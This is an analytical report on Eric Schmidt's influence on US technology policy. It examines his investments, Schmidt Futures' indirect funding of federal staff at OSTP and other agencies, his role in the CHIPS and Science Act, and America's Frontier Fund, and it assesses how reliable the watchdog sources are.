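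Schmidt's advice on how the Pentagon buys technology also suits startups. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, reports that he praised "other transaction" agreements to Congress in 2018 and recommended them in 2019 as chair of the Defense Innovation Board. These agreements let the Pentagon skip many of its standard contracting rules. They help new companies that cannot wait long for a contract, including many backed by venture investors, but they also come with less oversight. Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief who had encouraged using them in some cases, told the magazine that they carried a "risk of corruption." The article also repeats the older criticism of Schmidt's investments during the commission's work.

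By then, Schmidt was one of many targets of such complaints. During Expo week, Goldman (2025) reported in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* that the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, had accused AI companies in general of using subsidies and government contracts to reduce their own financial risk.

### The dispute over his motives

The suspicion that Schmidt exaggerates the threat from China for gain is older than SCSP. Fortune (2020) wrote that politicians and Schmidt, whom it described as an investor in AI startups with a huge Alphabet holding, "appear to be stoking fears" of Chinese dominance to create urgency about AI funding. Jeffrey Ding, then a Stanford researcher on Chinese AI, made a more careful version of the argument to Northrop in 2022. "There is an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities," he said, adding that he thought the United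 States had an enduring lead.

Ding was talking about how the commission's report described the competition and did not mention Schmidt's investments, though critics can easily read more into his remark. The incentive he described need not be financial. An official who wants a bigger budget or a researcher who wants attention also has a reason to make a rival look strong. Ding's objection would matter even if Schmidt had no investments, because Congress could waste money by acting on a mistaken view of China.

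Schmidt's defenders say he acts out of public spirit. "He could be spending his money on a yacht," said Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist, called him "100 percent sincere" and said he was motivated entirely by patriotism. Both men know Schmidt's work well, but neither is neutral. Atkinson had advised SCSP, and Rieschel had belonged to a China strategy group that Schmidt assembled in 2020. But Rieschel's firm had invested in many Chinese technology companies, so he had no obvious financial reason to welcome a harder American line toward China.

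The Hillhouse stake is weak evidence against the claim that Schmidt is acting out of financial self-interest. If he cared only about returns, he would have some reason to avoid policies that hurt Chinese AI companies while his foundation was invested in them. But that stake is worth $16 million and belongs to a charity, while Schmidt personally holds $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock. A purely selfish investor with those two holdings would still favor the American side.

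Schmidt's positions on regulation fit the self-interest account better than his calls for research money do, because weak antitrust enforcement helps the largest companies most. In a 2022 interview with Axios, he dismissed antitrust as "a domestic issue" and said the real issue was to compete against China and win. According to the Tech Transparency Project, he had argued in December 2021 that the government should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating AI, and in 2023 he opposed a six-month pause in developing new models because it would "simply benefit China." SCSP took a similar position in a blog post that, according to EPIC, attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" and "virtue signaling."

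Even this doesn't settle his motives, because someone who ran Google for a decade could sincerely believe that regulators do more harm than good. Schmidt has also been less hostile to China than his warnings to Congress suggest. According to a Tsinghua University summary of his 2019 meeting with Fu Ying, he said the United States should treat China as a competitor rather than an enemy and should allow it to develop AI. A critic might say he was telling each audience what it wanted to hear, but someone who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI without stopping China's progress would say roughly the same thing.

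Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former Defense Department official, thought the government needed people like Schmidt, however large their investments. "We cannot hermetically seal the government off from private interests," he told Northrop, though he wanted officials to follow the ethics procedures carefully. Bateman had himself asked Schmidt to write the foreword to a report. An SCSP spokesperson said that members of Congress and officials hear all sides and are responsible for their decisions.

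Both arguments are strongest when the people receiving the advice know about the adviser's interests. Jack Poulson, a former Google engineer who runs the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, said he had "never heard" how to mitigate the conflicts created by closer ties with the private sector. Federal ethics rules at least partly addressed those conflicts for the commission, but they do not cover SCSP's work.

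## Payments for government staff and a fund for strategic technology

Schmidt advised the government himself, and his philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, helped pay people who worked inside federal agencies. He also gave early money to America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit that hoped to invest government funds in strategic technology. The law appears to allow the staff payments, although lawyers in the White House science office objected to the office's ties with Schmidt. Criticism of the fund is based more on what its founders hoped to gain than on federal money it received.

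### How a nonprofit can pay federal staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from outside the federal government for short periods. The agency draws up an agreement covering the assignment's goals, the person's salary and supervision, and how conflict-of-interest law applies. The agency, the person's home organization or both may pay. Universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits can lend staff this way, but companies cannot, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023).

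That rule excluded Schmidt Futures, which operates through a Delaware company. But The Washington Times (2022) pointed out that a company may give money to a nonprofit that then pays the staff. In this case the nonprofit was the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group whose Day One Project places fellows in government jobs.

Borrowed staff must follow federal ethics law, including the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, which treats an outside employer's financial interests as the employee's own. But the Federation employed the fellows, and Schmidt was only one of its donors, so his investments would not normally count as theirs. Blevins and Roan suggested that Congress consider whether the rules address nonprofits funded by industry or other private sources.

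### The White House science office

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy across the government, including on AI. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures was indirectly paying two OSTP employees. More than a dozen others had some past affiliation with Schmidt, according to Northrop's summary of the article.

Eric Lander, who ran OSTP until February 2022, had known Schmidt for years and had served with him on President Obama's science council and the Defense Innovation Board. After President Biden nominated Lander to run OSTP, Schmidt gave $150 million to the Broad Institute, the research center Lander had led. That figure comes from *Eric Schmidt, Inc*, a report summary by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group.

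The best evidence of how the payments worked is an internal email from August 2021. In it, Elaine Ho, an OSTP deputy chief of staff, wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks at OSTP as a Federation fellow. He then became its acting chief of staff and his fellowship ended, according to an oversight letter to OSTP's director from Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that drew on Politico's reporting (Grassley 2023).

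Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) rejected the charge of undue influence. The company said it was "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" contributing to the Federation's fund, which a neutral party distributed to agencies according to need. It said it had no control over appointments and that OSTP kept "full discretion" over hiring and policy. It also cited the 1976 law that created OSTP, under which the director is to use personnel from outside organizations.

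Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors, but it may have provided more than a twentieth of the money. Schmidt Futures and the Federation said that no funder provided more than 30 percent, a limit that still allows a large share, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group. Ho's email also casts doubt on the pool's neutrality, because it tied Schmidt Futures to one named person's salary. But Ho said the Department of Energy had secured the money, so the email does not show that Schmidt Futures picked Aidinoff.

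The evidence better supports the company's description of OSTP as "chronically underfunded." In fiscal 2022 the office's own budget paid for the equivalent of 26 full-time employees, while its staff list that October had 136 names. Borrowed staff and fellows had made up about two-thirds of the office under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and more than half under George W. Bush and Trump. But borrowed staff usually come from other federal agencies. In February 2020 OSTP had 34 people on loan from agencies, compared with four on assignment from outside the federal government under the 1970 act and five fellows. By July 2023 it had not published the same breakdown for the Biden years.

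Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, said that she and her colleagues on the legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures" and feared the organization's influence. FedManager's *Lawmakers Urge POTUS to Nominate OSTP Director Amid Ethical Concerns* (2022) quoted her and reported that the concerns also covered travel funding and an unpaid consultant. In March 2022 the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a complaint with the federal Office of Special Counsel. According to the complaint and press accounts, the legal team had raised possible conflicts over the course of a year, and Lander had bullied its members as a result.

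Lander had resigned the month before, after an investigation found credible evidence that he had bullied staff. That finding did not settle whether the ties to Schmidt were improper. The White House said that Schmidt had no unusual ties to the office and that officials had handled any ethical issues appropriately. Wallace's account is strong evidence that insiders saw an appearance of a conflict. Schmidt Futures responded that Politico had given no example of Schmidt Futures staff making a policy decision through OSTP, and the later congressional letters and watchdog reports did not give one either.

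### Fellows in other agencies

The Federation's fellows also worked well beyond the White House, including at the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation. In December 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*, published the same week, counted at least 24 fellows, 22 from the Federation's current list and two more from archived copies of the web page.

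These counts are a better measure of the program's size than of Schmidt's influence, because several donors paid into the fund and the group found close personal ties to Schmidt for only a few fellows besides the two at OSTP. One, at the Department of Education, called himself a "Schmidt Impact Fellow" and advised Schmidt Futures. Another had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship.

The most awkward case was a fellow at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Archived staff pages indicated that he worked for Schmidt Futures at the same time. If so, the conflict statute would have treated his outside employer's financial interests as his own. The Federation removed his name from its list between 23 and 29 March 2022, around the time of Politico's first article. The Tech Transparency Project suspected concealment but did not establish the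 reason.

The group's attempts to connect fellows' work to Schmidt's investments are weaker. The Federation placed at least six fellows at the Department of Energy, and Schmidt had invested in clean energy startups, but so had many other investors. Another fellow worked on immigration and AI at the citizenship agency. The group said that Rebellion Defense "appears to have contracts" with that agency, citing an interview in which a Rebellion engineer recalled meeting some of the company's founders while working with the agency. That does not show that a contract existed.

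### What Congress asked

Republicans in both chambers wrote to the White House in 2022 about alleged financial conflicts at OSTP, according to Research Professional News' *Politicians demand answers over alleged conflicts of interest*. That July, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the nomination of Arati Prabhakar, Biden's choice to succeed Lander. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, said there was "something unseemly" about a billionaire's foundation reportedly paying OSTP staff indirectly. He also asked Prabhakar to address her own business ties with Schmidt, according to the committee's *Wicker Remarks at Nomination Hearing*.

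On 10 January 2023, Grassley asked OSTP for a list of everyone there on outside assignments, with their duties, and asked which of them the Federation had paid. He also requested the written agreements for each assignment, OSTP's communications with Schmidt Futures, and a description of how OSTP checked for conflicts of interest. Unlike the press reports, these records could show whether a fellow had worked on matters that affected Schmidt's companies. Grassley gave OSTP two weeks to reply.

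Grassley wrote to ten departments, agencies and offices in all, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a notice from COSSA, an association of social science groups. COSSA doubted that the inquiry would get far while Democrats controlled the Senate. It is unconfirmed what the agencies sent him or whether the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive-branch ethics programs, ever ruled on the payments. In July 2023 Blevins and Roan still listed possible violations of conflict-of-interest policy among the issues Congress might want to clarify.

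OSTP has continued to depend on outsiders since the dispute. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) lists 21 full-time employees at OSTP and 128 confidential financial disclosure reports that people connected with the office had to file. The office therefore has to check the finances of several times as many people as it employs.

### Schmidt and the CHIPS and Science Act

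The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, and a 25% tax credit for chipmakers' capital investments. It also authorized $10 billion for regional technology hubs. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (2023) argued that Schmidt and his associates did much to shape the law and stood to profit from it.

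Schmidt's support for the legislation is well documented, largely because he was open about it. Chuck Schumer sent Schmidt his draft research plan in 2019 and later said publicly that he had "received input" from Schmidt. Schumer and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the plan in 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act, but it died in committee. In April 2021 Schmidt and a group of former national security leaders urged Biden to support it, and the sponsors reintroduced it a week later.

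The Senate then made the plan part of a larger bill. Senator Michael Bennet said that his amendments drew on the recommendations of the AI commission, which Schmidt still chaired. After the Senate passed the bill in June, Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role." He signed another letter to congressional leaders in February 2022 and joined a Commerce Department panel promoting the bill in March. He also argued for it twice in the *Wall Street Journal* that summer, shortly before Congress gave final approval in late July.

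The Tech Transparency Project also speculated that Schmidt may have inspired the name "Endless Frontier," because he and Lander had praised a 1945 government report of nearly that title in a 2017 article. The report is well known in American science policy, so the sponsors could easily have known of it without Schmidt. The group noted that he had given more than $3 million to a political committee allied with Schumer, but did not link the donations to any change in the bill.

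Schmidt's input on Schumer's 2019 draft is also not evidence that he helped design the $52 billion semiconductor program. The draft was a plan for research. Schmidt clearly campaigned for chip funding too, but he did so in letters he signed in 2021 and 2022, which treated it as an addition to the Endless Frontier Act.

Schmidt had a financial interest in semiconductors. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm he founded, held nearly a million shares in the chipmaker Navitas. Steel Perlot, a company he chaired, joined a $4 million funding round for a semiconductor startup less than three weeks after Biden signed the act. The Schmidt Family Foundation owned shares in Micron, Nvidia and other chip companies, though the gains belong to the foundation. In July 2022 Schmidt called the bill "vital" in a letter to the *Journal* without mentioning his investments.

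A spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements." No such requirement applies to a letter to a newspaper. The group did not show that any of his companies had received money under the act.

### America's Frontier Fund

People close to Schmidt were setting up an investment fund while the bill was before Congress. Their model was In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed nonprofit that invests in technology useful to intelligence agencies. The Day One Project had proposed a similar fund that would invest $5 billion of federal money a year for ten years. On 1 September 2021, Jordan Blashek of Schmidt Futures incorporated America's Frontier Fund. Gilman Louie, who had run In-Q-Tel, served on Schmidt's AI commission and chaired the Federation's board, became its chief executive.

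In its registration documents, the fund forecast $100 million in contracts from government agencies by the end of 2023, and a job advertisement named the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy as its "primary government clients."

Schmidt and the investor Peter Thiel provided the initial grants. A spokesperson for the fund told Northrop that neither man sat on the board and that they had "no role in investment decisions." The grants were charitable, so they did not entitle Schmidt to a share of the fund's profits. But the fund could still put public money into companies he already owned, and people who had worked for him might favor those companies without being asked. The Tech Transparency Project raised this possibility but named no company that both Schmidt and the fund had backed.

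The group did find that the founders had approached the White House early. On a Tuesday in July 2021, Chris McGuire, an OSTP adviser who had worked for the AI commission, emailed Louie about "the initiative that we discussed on Friday." Blashek replied with a briefing on the planned fund, and Louie met McGuire on 4 August. The Friday McGuire mentioned was the first full day of a Schmidt Futures retreat at a private resort in Montana. The company had invited Lander and his family to fly there on a chartered jet.

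The emails show that the founders discussed the fund with OSTP, but the connection to the retreat is an inference. The fund said that neither Louie nor Blashek attended, so their talk with McGuire probably took place elsewhere. Lander's spokesperson said that Lander had reimbursed "all applicable expenses" and that the White House counsel's office had approved the trip. Even so, Lander, who directed OSTP, had accepted an invitation from an organization whose employee was seeking OSTP's support, and that is enough to create an appearance of a conflict.

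The fund also said that it "applauded" the CHIPS Act but "did not lobby for its passage." This is hard to accept if "lobby" has its ordinary meaning. The fund paid the law firm Arnold & Porter at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022, and advertised for a legislative director to work on microelectronics and national security legislation. Louie sent testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May, and the fund's social media posts urged readers to "act now." The denial could still be legally true, because federal disclosure law does not count testimony or public statements as lobbying, and the Tech Transparency Project did not say which bills the law firm worked on.

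In November 2022 New Mexico's investment council approved $100 million for Frontier Fund I, a for-profit fund managed by America's Frontier Fund, to help create technology startups in Albuquerque. In March 2023 one of the fund's partners said he hoped governments would be among its investors. America's Frontier Fund told the Tech Transparency Project, "We have not applied for nor have we received any CHIPS Act funding." That statement did not rule out applications by companies it had backed. It is unconfirmed whether the fund or those companies have received federal money since July 2023.

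### How far to trust the watchdogs

Much of this evidence comes from groups that campaign against Schmidt or the technology industry. The current funders of the Tech Transparency Project and the Bull Moose Project are unconfirmed. The Tech Transparency Project's work is easier to trust where it relies on emails, lobbying disclosures, archived web pages and corporate filings, which others can check. It is much less reliable on motive. In a December 2022 report, the group accused Schmidt of "exploiting" the staffing program to "install his allies," although the program is legal and the group could tie only a few of the 24 fellows closely to him.

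The Bull Moose Project also cites tax records, business documents and financial disclosures, but its summary is careless with facts. It dates the rocket company Astra's stock market listing to 2012 instead of 2021. It says that Schmidt Futures paid "several" OSTP officials, while other accounts describe two people whom it paid indirectly. The project's map of 523 people and organizations around Schmidt shows how well connected he is, but not that any of these connections involved favors.

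Its claim about the robotics company Covariant deserves more attention than the map. Schmidt had invested in Radical Ventures, a venture fund that backed Covariant in 2020 and 2021. The AI commission's final report then named Covariant among the companies that might come to dominate robotics software, although SCSP says the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies. Schmidt's stake was indirect, and he may not have known about it or written the passage. But the passage is much more closely tied to his investments than a general call for spending on AI, and the commission's drafts could show who added the company's name.
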